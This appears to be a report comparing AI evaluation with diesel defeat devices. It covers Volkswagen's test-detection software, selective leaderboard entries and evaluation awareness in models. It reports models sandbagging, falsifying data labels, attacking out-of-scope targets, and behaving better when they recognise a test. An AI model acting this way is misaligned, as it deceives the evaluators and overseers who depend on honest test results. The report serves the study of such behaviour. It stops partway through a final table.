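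Newer methods may make it easier to recover hidden capabilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a technique that intervenes in a model's internal workings instead of retraining it. On questions held back for testing, it recovered 90 to 101% of the hidden performance, while a random intervention recovered none. The technique matched fine-tuning across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still described fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

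Both techniques require access that assessors usually lack. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning and full access to a model's internals as "white-box" access, their highest category, but assessors often get only the model's outputs. An assessor who doubts the developer's guidance would therefore need the developer's permission to use the best-tested method of checking it.

### Is reputation enough?

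One might reply that this checking is unnecessary, because a developer caught giving bad guidance would lose the trust of governments, customers and its own staff. After release, thousands of users will look for better ways to run the model. If they quickly find one that the assessor never heard about, the developer will have to explain why.

The argument is about expected cost. Suppose withholding a technique is worth $B$ to the developer, exposure would cost it $L$, and the chance of exposure is $q$. Reputation deters the developer only if

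$$qL > B$$

$L$ may well be enormous, but $q$ is the product of three chances: that somebody finds the better setup, that they can show the developer already knew about it, and that they are willing to say so publicly. If those chances were 80%, 20% and 50%, $q$ would be 8%, and the loss from exposure would have to be more than twelve times the developer's gain. These numbers are invented, but there is evidence about which of the chances are likely to be low.

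If a model is widely used, someone will probably find a better setup. OpenAI recommends compaction and retained reasoning to all its API customers, so it would look foolish if it hid them from assessors. Concern for reputation should be a good deterrent against hiding documented features like these.

It probably works much less well for internal tools, because outsiders can't easily prove what a developer knew. A company that hadn't discovered a technique looks the same from outside as one that kept quiet about it. Even written assertions like those OpenAI gave METR are hard to disprove without the company's records.

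Evaluators may also be unwilling to speak. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access and tokens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR is candid about the effects of this dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Any of the four companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected this design and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant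 to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think it would suppress a serious finding. But a suspicion that a developer had held back a useful prompt would often be the kind of unflattering claim that is hard to defend.

Closer access makes an assessor more likely to learn what the developer knew, but the public may still not learn it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, and did so, which means readers know that important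 evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

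## Defeat devices: vehicles that recognised the test

A developer that sets up a harness or writes elicitation guidance influences a test from outside the product. A manufacturer can also design the product itself to perform differently during a test, even when the testers do everything right. A defeat device is a part or program that weakens a car's emission controls outside the conditions of the official test. Most of the cases concern nitrogen oxides (NOx), harmful gases that diesel engines produce in large quantities. People can work out a car's CO2 emissions from fuel receipts but not its NOx emissions, so for years the laboratory result was often the only NOx figure available.

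### What the law forbids

Under American law, a defeat device is a type of auxiliary emission control device, which is any part or program that senses something, such as temperature or engine speed, and adjusts the emission controls in response. A modern engine has many of these, and most are harmless. One counts as a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use".

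*How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, lists four exceptions to the ban on defeat devices. A device is legal if the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it operates, if the vehicle needs it to protect against damage or accident, if it does no more than help the engine start, or if it is only for emergency vehicles.

The EU's definition, which the Dutch approval authority RDW reproduces in *Light-Duty Vehicles*, is very similar. It covers any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work, and so makes them less effective in normal use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) bans such devices unless they are justified for "protecting the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle".

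Neither definition covers the tricks that lowered official CO2 figures. A full battery or hard tyres make the test car unusually favourable, but they don't sense anything or switch anything off. Calibration is harder to classify. Engineers have to decide how much exhaust treatment to apply at each speed and load. If they concentrate on the speeds and loads in the official test, the car will pollute less under those conditions than elsewhere, even without a separate test mode.

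The two legal systems differed more in procedure than in wording. In the US, manufacturers applying for approval had to list every auxiliary device, justify it and state which parameters it sensed (ICCT, 2016). US regulators may also look for a defeat device by testing a car on driving cycles other than the official one, and once they designate a design for investigation, the Code of Federal Regulations puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The EU's definition was not explicitly linked to a list of devices. DefTerre (2016) argued that the American rule did not let carmakers decide for themselves which devices they had to disclose.

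### Fines before Volkswagen's scandal

As early as 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices. Some of its cars had temperature-sensitive switches that turned off emission controls in the cold. Volkswagen paid $120,000 the next year without admitting wrongdoing.

General Motors' Cadillacs of 1991 to 1995 used the air conditioning setting to detect when they were not being tested, because laboratories tested cars with it off. When it was on, the engine switched to a richer mixture of fuel and air, which fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

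In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled a much larger case. The engines' software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady motorway driving, which made up little of the official test. The change saved fuel but raised NOx emissions. The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties and committed about $1 billion in total. The settlement also led to emission standards for heavy engines in actual use, according to Kappanna (2015) in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, though passenger cars still had to pass only laboratory tests.

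Manufacturers often settled such cases without admitting guilt, and some argued that their device was legal because it solved a performance problem, as *Volkswagen's emissions cheating scandal has a long, complicated history* (2017) recounts. The argument had some basis, since the Cadillacs did stall.

### Volkswagen's "acoustic condition"

Volkswagen's later device was a program in the engine control unit, the computer that reads the engine's sensors and controls its valves and fuel injectors. Bosch made the unit and wrote its software. Carmakers adapted the software to each model by setting constants, such as time limits and temperature thresholds. Contag and colleagues worked from the software and from Bosch's technical documents, which car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They could not be sure the documents were authentic, but they confirmed key parts matched the code.

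The documents call the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition", and its first use was to alter fuel injection. It worked as follows.

1. When the engine started, the software checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. In one version the temperatures had to be between −50 and 140°C and the pressure at least 795 hectopascals, so almost any start below about 2,000 metres qualified. The car then entered test mode.
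2. A timer or a count of engine revolutions could end test mode, if the manufacturer had set a limit for it.
3. From about May 2007 the software also measured the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance it had travelled. It compared these with stored profiles of official test cycles.
4. If the car had strayed from every profile, the software switched to road mode. It could return to test mode only when the engine next started.

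Each profile consisted of two curves, a lower limit $L_i(t)$ and an upper limit $U_i(t)$ on the distance $d$ that a car could have covered after $t$ seconds of that cycle. Leaving aside the other ways of ending it, test mode continued at time $t$ as long as, for at least one profile $i$,

$$L_i(s) \le d(s) \le U_i(s) \quad \text{for every } s \le t$$

For example, a car on the NEDC, the European laboratory cycle, covers about 4 km in its first 780 seconds. In the same time, a commuter might cover 15 km on a motorway or 1 km in a traffic jam, and neither trip would match the European profile. The motorway trip might still match the profile of an American highway cycle for a while, and the car's emissions would stay low until it no longer did.

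The software therefore assumed a test until it could rule one out. This made sense for the manufacturer because mistaking a regulator's test for ordinary driving could make the car fail, while the opposite mistake only meant that it ran cleanly for a few more minutes.

The two modes used different settings for fuel injection and for exhaust-gas recirculation, which feeds some exhaust back into the engine. More recirculation lowers NOx but produces more soot, which fills the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, while the standard required 120,000. Reducing recirculation on the road would spare the filter but increase NOx. Several Volkswagen models also reportedly injected less urea into the exhaust outside the test. Urea, sold as AdBlue, is used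 to remove NOx in cars with the more expensive type of catalyst.

The device grew over time. A Bosch document from June 2005 has no cycle profiles, and the acoustic condition affects only fuel injection and fuel pressure. By March 2009 there were seven profiles and ten affected subsystems. Software for the Passat dated 3 December 2014 added a check of the steering wheel's angle, which helps detect a test because drivers don't steer a car on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the investigation prompted the change.

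### Finding the device in the code

Contag and colleagues also built a tool, CurveDiff, that looks for this kind of detector without running the software. It finds each place where the program reads a value from a stored curve, then looks for pairs of readings that use the same input, the elapsed time, on two different curves. For each pair, it checks whether the program then tests if the distance lies between the two results. Finally, it compares the curves with the official test cycles.

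The tool flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images, which are copies of the software for particular models and versions. In at least 268 of the 406, the acoustic condition could affect exhaust-gas recirculation, and in 247 of those the stored settings confirmed that it did. These are counts of software versions rather than cars, so they don't show what share of Volkswagens had a working defeat device. Some versions may also have contained the code with constants that disabled it.

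CurveDiff looks for curves, so it would miss a simpler design that the researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. This car stores NOx in a catalyst that has to purge itself every few minutes, which burns extra fuel. The software had two sets of rules for purging, labelled "homologation" (type approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a purge only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started and before the car had used 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, by which time the NEDC would have finished, the car purged less often.

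Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared. A timer that keeps a car clean for its first 27 minutes will get it through a 20-minute test, though the timer arguably doesn't detect anything, since it runs the same way on every journey. The study also found strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that the carmakers had then enabled them, so the two companies shared a supplier as well as an incentive.

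Researchers could find the defeat device's code because programmers had written the test detector as an explicit rule. An AI model that learns during training to recognise tests has no such rule for an auditor to look up.

### Three cars in California

The people who exposed Volkswagen found the fraud by accident. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict NOx limits, and assumed that diesels sold in the United States already did. It requested proposals in November 2012, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, and hired a team at West Virginia University.

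Between March and May 2013 the team tested three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW. They installed a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), which samples exhaust as the car drives, and followed set routes chosen to represent driving in California's main population centres. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* adds that they drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. They also tested the two Volkswagens on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

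Both Volkswagens met the NOx standard on the rollers. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports. The BMW generally stayed within the standard on the same kinds of route, which made it hard to blame the Volkswagens' results on the measuring equipment or the driving. Three cars are too few to support conclusions about diesels in general.

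Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, without accusing anyone of cheating. The measurements alone couldn't prove cheating, because a faulty part could also raise emissions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December announced a voluntary recall to update the software. In 2015, California's regulator tested updated cars on the road and in the laboratory, where it repeated one part of the official cycle and found that NOx emissions rose as the run continued. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels unless the company explained the emissions, and on 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to a defeat device.

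On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation alleging that about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015 had emissions up to 40 times the permitted level. American law required manufacturers to list auxiliary devices in their applications, so the EPA could also accuse Volkswagen of omitting this one. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, compared with the roughly $120,000 it had paid in 1974.

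The official test would not have exposed the software, however carefully it was run. Regulators standardise and publish the cycle so that any laboratory can reproduce a result, and Volkswagen's engineers used the published cycle to write their profiles. A second laboratory would have got the same clean result and seemed to confirm the first. Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, said in a UC San Diego news release, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore". He was right about the standard cycle, but California's repeated cycle also ran on a dynamometer (a set of rollers), and it revealed high emissions because Volkswagen had not prepared for it. The EPA had long had the power to run unannounced cycles of this kind, but American regulators evidently used it too little on diesel cars, which were a small part of their market.

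### Protecting the engine

Unlike Volkswagen, most European manufacturers didn't have to hide a device. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models outside the laboratory. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Hard driving doesn't explain this, because the UK government's *Vehicle emissions testing programme* found a large gap between laboratory and track emissions even when its drivers followed the laboratory cycle's speeds.

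Part of the explanation was the "thermal window", the range of temperatures in which exhaust-gas recirculation works fully. Outside that range, the software reduces recirculation or turns it off. Manufacturers defended this under the engine-protection exception, arguing that in cold air, moisture and soot form deposits that clog the recirculation valve and eventually damage the engine. The laboratory was always at 20 to 30°C, so a car whose window closed at 15°C could still pass every official test. Much of northern Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year.

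This defence was possible because the exception was vague. The regulation did not define "damage", or specify how imminent it had to be or how strong a justification had to be. European manufacturers also didn't have to give the authorities a full list of their devices, so in practice a company could decide for itself that a device qualified and tell nobody. Worse, a company that bought a cheap valve prone to clogging had a better excuse for switching it off than one that paid for a sturdier design.

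The EU Court of Justice first ruled on the exception in December 2020, more than thirteen years after the regulation, in a case about Volkswagen-type software. It held that a device must protect the engine from "sudden and exceptional damage" and that only immediate risks that make driving hazardous can justify it, as Bloomberg's *Volkswagen Loses EU Top Court Ruling in Diesel Scandal* (2020) reported. Ageing and clogging don't qualify. According to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021), the court also read the definition of a defeat device broadly, to include software that improves emission control during approval tests even if the same improvement occasionally occurs on the road.

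In July 2022, the European Court of Justice applied this to thermal windows in *Case C‑128/20*. The car fully recirculated its exhaust gas only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court held that this was a defeat device. It added that the exception could not cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year to protect the engine, since the exception would then apply more often than the ban. This reasoning is persuasive, but the ruling came when many of the cars were already about ten years old.

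### The English litigation

English courts initially moved in the same direction. In 2020 the High Court ruled against Volkswagen in a case brought by about 91,000 owners and lessees, and the company settled in 2022 (The Global Legal Post, *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in 'behemoth' diesel emissions litigation*). About 1.6 million people then sued other manufacturers. The trial covered 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, which allegedly contained roughly 40 defeat devices between them. The High Court (2026) noted that nobody alleged a device identical to Volkswagen's and that only about seven were alleged to recognise the test cycle.

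Lady Justice Cockerill rejected most of the claims on 10 July 2026. According to the High Court's summary of the ruling, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses that feature. Showing that the controls work less well on the road is not enough. Cockerill also declined to follow the EU court's 2022 ruling, which did not bind her because it came after Brexit. She found that the EU ruling rested on a factual error and had flaws in its reasoning, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026).

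The narrow definition has some support. The regulation includes the words "for the purpose of", and both sides agreed that these cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road. If every calibration that raised road emissions were illegal, the ban on defeat devices would come close to imposing a road limit that legislators had not enacted. But the narrow definition also makes the engine-protection exception much less important, because a manufacturer whose thermal window isn't a defeat device doesn't need an exception. Cockerill, like the EU court, would have limited that exception to immediate risks.

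Her reading of "normal" conditions would have protected manufacturers too. According to a later ruling by another judge in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Constable, 2026), it covers temperatures from 3 to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and up to 95% of the engine's range of torque or speed. The lower temperature limit seems generous to manufacturers, because British drivers often start their cars below 3°C in winter.

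Cockerill also recorded what she would have found under the claimants' definition. The figures below come from Constable and from a news item by Brick Court Chambers (2026), a group of barristers. All the allegations against Ford failed, and Constable lists no alternative count for it.

| Manufacturer | Devices alleged | Prohibited | Prohibited on the claimants' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 10 | 1 | 1 |
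| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Both prohibited devices were closely matched to the laboratory test, the NEDC. Mercedes' device controlled the coolant temperature and ran on a timer. At the temperatures the test permitted, the timer lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes removed the device with a software update in December 2015. Peugeot-Citroën's device split each injection of fuel in two, mainly to reduce noise and soot, but its operating conditions coincided with the hardest part of the NEDC, and in road tests it ran for one second.

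The High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, as Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports, but they intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly. A successful appeal could change the outcome considerably, because Cockerill found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles and the claimants calculate that their definition would have raised the number to 12. Constable let the autumn trial on damages go ahead only for Mercedes. The company has told the court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

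## Which version of the model is tested, and whether it recognises the test

A developer can save dozens of versions of a model under one name, so the version that earns a score may differ from the one people use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its success on LMArena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta's launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, gave a rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick.

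The experimental version of Maverick ranked second. The version anyone could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta had customised the experimental version to please human voters and should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. But when LMArena adjusted statistically for length and formatting, that version fell only to fifth, so something else about it must also have appealed to voters.

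The 30 places exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had almost the same score. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also notes a partial defence for Meta: the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the model's uneven performance elsewhere on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. That could explain some users' complaints, but not why Meta had entered a different version. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said as he left the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

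### The best of 27

Meta had also tested many versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on LMArena's main leaderboard in March 2025, and 43 including its image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. A private variant competes under an alias, and its developer can see the score and decide not to release that version. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

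This practice can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that a developer enters $N$ versions with the same true rating $\beta$, and that chance shifts each measured rating by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer keeps only the highest, its expected rating is

$$E[\text{best}] = \beta + m_N\,\sigma$$

where $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A single entry has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations too high. With 27 entries, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.9772^{27}$, or 46%, and the best is two standard deviations too high on average.

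To gauge the noise in practice, Singh and colleagues entered one checkpoint of a Cohere model twice without telling LMArena that the two entries were identical. The ratings were 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, $\sigma$ is about 11 points.

| Equally good entries | Average excess of the best (standard deviations) | Excess in points if $\sigma = 11$ |
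|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

These figures don't estimate what Meta gained, since its variants presumably differed in quality and nobody outside has all their scores.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlap, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who keeps only the best score exploits this noise, which was large enough here for four other models to rank between the two entries. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 5. This estimate and the one from the Cohere entries could both be right if those entries had fewer votes, because noise shrinks as votes accumulate.

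LMArena has a stronger case against the paper's simulation, which used an arbitrary amount of variation between entries. The paper also describes the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena adds that any developer may enter several variants, and that scores inflated by luck fall as people keep voting after a release. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

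New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. LMArena thinks it is good that developers can use its votes to find their best model. This is reasonable if developers release the winning version and their customers want what the voters want. LMArena says it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but Maverick's published score came from a different version. Willison objects that a company can still enter dozens of models and quietly drop the losers. Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena permanently publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time.

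Selective reporting can also make a model look safer. If a developer ran a threshold test on 27 equally capable checkpoints and reported only the lowest score, that score would be two standard deviations too low on average. An assessor could correct for chance by testing that checkpoint again, but the new score could still mislead if the developer released a checkpoint with different capabilities.

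### What each version can support

The right version to test depends on what the assessor wants to learn. An assessor who wants to know what customers will encounter needs the deployed product, with all its filters. But if that product refuses a request, the assessor learns little about what someone could do after getting past the filters or stealing the model.

| Version | What a test of it can support | What it leaves open |
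|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | When an ability or tendency appeared in training | Whether later training changed it |
| Final checkpoint | How the finished model behaves by itself | Effects of the filters and monitors around it |
| Version with fewer safeguards | The most the model can do | Whether an outsider could get the same help from the product |
| Deployed product | What users can get on the date of the test | Hidden abilities, and the effect of later updates |

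OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the developer's safety results for the model, describes several versions of it. The US and UK government testers each received one version representative of the launched model and another that refused less often. In its hacking tests, the US center used the first version until it refused, then used the second for help. Using both makes sense for estimating the model's ability, but it would overstate what an ordinary customer could get.

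SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, tested two earlier checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week with the content filters off. The checkpoints still refused often enough on one set of tasks to limit the analysis, because switching off an external filter doesn't undo a model's training to refuse. They also differed slightly from the deployed model, on which SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. Until it did, its findings were good evidence about GPT-5.5's general ability but weaker evidence about the deployed model specifically.

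Two products with different names may differ only in their safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. Testing Mythos can therefore show a lot about what Fable could do without its classifiers, but almost nothing about how well those classifiers work.

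A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns that its system cards compare each new model with the latest versions of older models, so the older models' scores may differ from those published at launch. UK AISI has suggested retesting a deployed system after significant changes, such as new tools or further training for a specific field.

### Risks that appear during training

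Testing the exact final model may still come too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that such a model could escape detection if it avoided obvious misbehaviour while its developer had effective oversight, and if nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict its behaviour in other circumstances. A model might reach this state gradually, in which case an earlier checkpoint might show clear signs of scheming that further training then removed.

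Suppose that halfway through training, a model begins to reason about deceiving its developer. The developer notices and adds training examples of honest reasoning, and the passages about deception disappear. The final checkpoint would look the same whether this had fixed the problem or only taught the model to stop writing such passages. An assessor who knew about the episode could design tests to distinguish the two, but one who received only the final checkpoint would have no particular reason to try.

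Apollo proposes that assessors test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Reviewing those responses matters because many corrections, each sensible on its own, can together train the model to satisfy the developer's checks.

Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is "very uncertain" about this. It also acknowledges nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. But the case for testing intermediate checkpoints is strong even if scheming turns out to be rare, because the tests can run alongside training without delaying a release. It is harder to argue for opening all the training data, because it is among a developer's most valuable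 secrets.

Staff may also use a powerful model long before customers do. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". OpenAI seems to agree at least in part. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that must take place before Astra models become widely available inside the company. OpenAI runs these tests itself, and Apollo wants outsiders to have access at this stage too. Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer, are one way to provide it.

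### A recognised test and correct answers

Meta's two different results for Maverick came from two versions of the model. A single Volkswagen with a defeat device could produce different emissions results because the device detected when the car was being tested. The claim that AI models contain something similar rests mainly on tests of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

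Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead the developer to block the model's release or remove some of its abilities. Apollo compared the model's answers and written reasoning with those from a condition without this incentive to underperform.

GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on the main task, even with an incentive to score below 50%, and 100% on two simpler tasks. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of samples in the main task's sandbagging condition, compared with none in the counterfactual. In some samples it called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

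This is good news for measuring ability, because correct answers count as successes whether or not the model recognised the test. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 wouldn't sandbag elsewhere. The model may have answered correctly because it had no inclination to sandbag, or because it recognised that it was being tested for sandbagging. Apollo's comparison can't separate these explanations, because it changed the incentive but not whether the situation looked real. The incentive itself probably revealed that the situation was a test.

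OpenAI similarly treats the result as reassuring but cautions against overinterpreting it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5, sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any task of this kind. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the newer model may be better at recognising the test.

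### Recognition in newer models

Later models mention tests more often. The rates below, from Apollo, are the share of samples in which a model expressed evaluation awareness in its reasoning. The two rounds used different tests and settings, so the rates are comparable only within a round.

| Apollo's test round | Model | Samples with evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, pre-release | 11.7% |
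| April 2026 | GPT-5.4, pre-release | 17.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 22.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.5, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, "max" reasoning effort | 50.6% |

Astra misbehaved rarely in this round. On one simulated research task it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. Anthropic had been similarly cautious in October 2025. Its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), omitted full results from one set of tests because the model so often recognised the scenarios.

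Because Apollo's scenarios are artificial and models might recognise them as tests, OpenAI also tested Astra on 54,218 real programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to a certain point, had Astra write the next turn in the normal Codex harness, and simulated the tools' responses. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these cases and Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, which shows that models sometimes suspect a test during real work.

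The same experiment also provides a rough check on whether recognition explains Astra's better behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model showed awareness of the simulation, the difference was about 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra had behaved well mainly because it noticed the simulation. This result is mildly reassuring, but the numbers of flags are small, and OpenAI could exclude only cases in which a model had put its awareness into words.

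Models may often recognise tests without saying so. Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than the measured rate suggests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, and they have less to read when a model writes less. Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity. Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings for Claude Fable 5 in a group of programming environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk. About 24% of training episodes showed signs that the model knew it was being graded, though it almost never said so.

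Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test would overstate the danger. AISI adds that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope, so a model that attacks only when it believes nothing is real wouldn't necessarily be safe.

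### What would count as proof

OpenAI distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. It calls reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model "metagaming". Acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result is "oversight gaming". To find cases of oversight gaming, OpenAI uses another model to check whether the reasoning seems to have led to the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this check doesn't provide causal evidence, since a model can mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway.

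Better evidence would come from pairs of tasks that are alike except that one looks like a test and the other looks like real use. For some behaviour such as falsifying data, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{looks real}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{looks like a test})$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, recognition is harmless, however often the model mentions it. A positive $\Delta$ for misbehaviour means the test makes the model look safer than it is. To show that recognition is the cause, rather than an accidental difference between the tasks, researchers also have to change the recognition itself and check whether the behaviour changes.

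*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. When Anthropic damped the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking hardly changed, according to a summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*. Damping internal activity might also weaken a model's refusals directly, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of an unrelated intervention of the same strength.

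Controls of this kind are easy to neglect. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a report in which UK AISI researchers complained that many tests for scheming lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Good controls also require many runs when the behaviour is rare. If Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs that looked like tests and twice as often in runs that looked real, an assessor with 10,000 runs of each would expect 17 cases in the first set and 34 in the second. About one time in three, the difference would not reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

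The size of $\Delta$ says nothing about what the developer intended, which takes a different kind of evidence.

| Situation | What would prove it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
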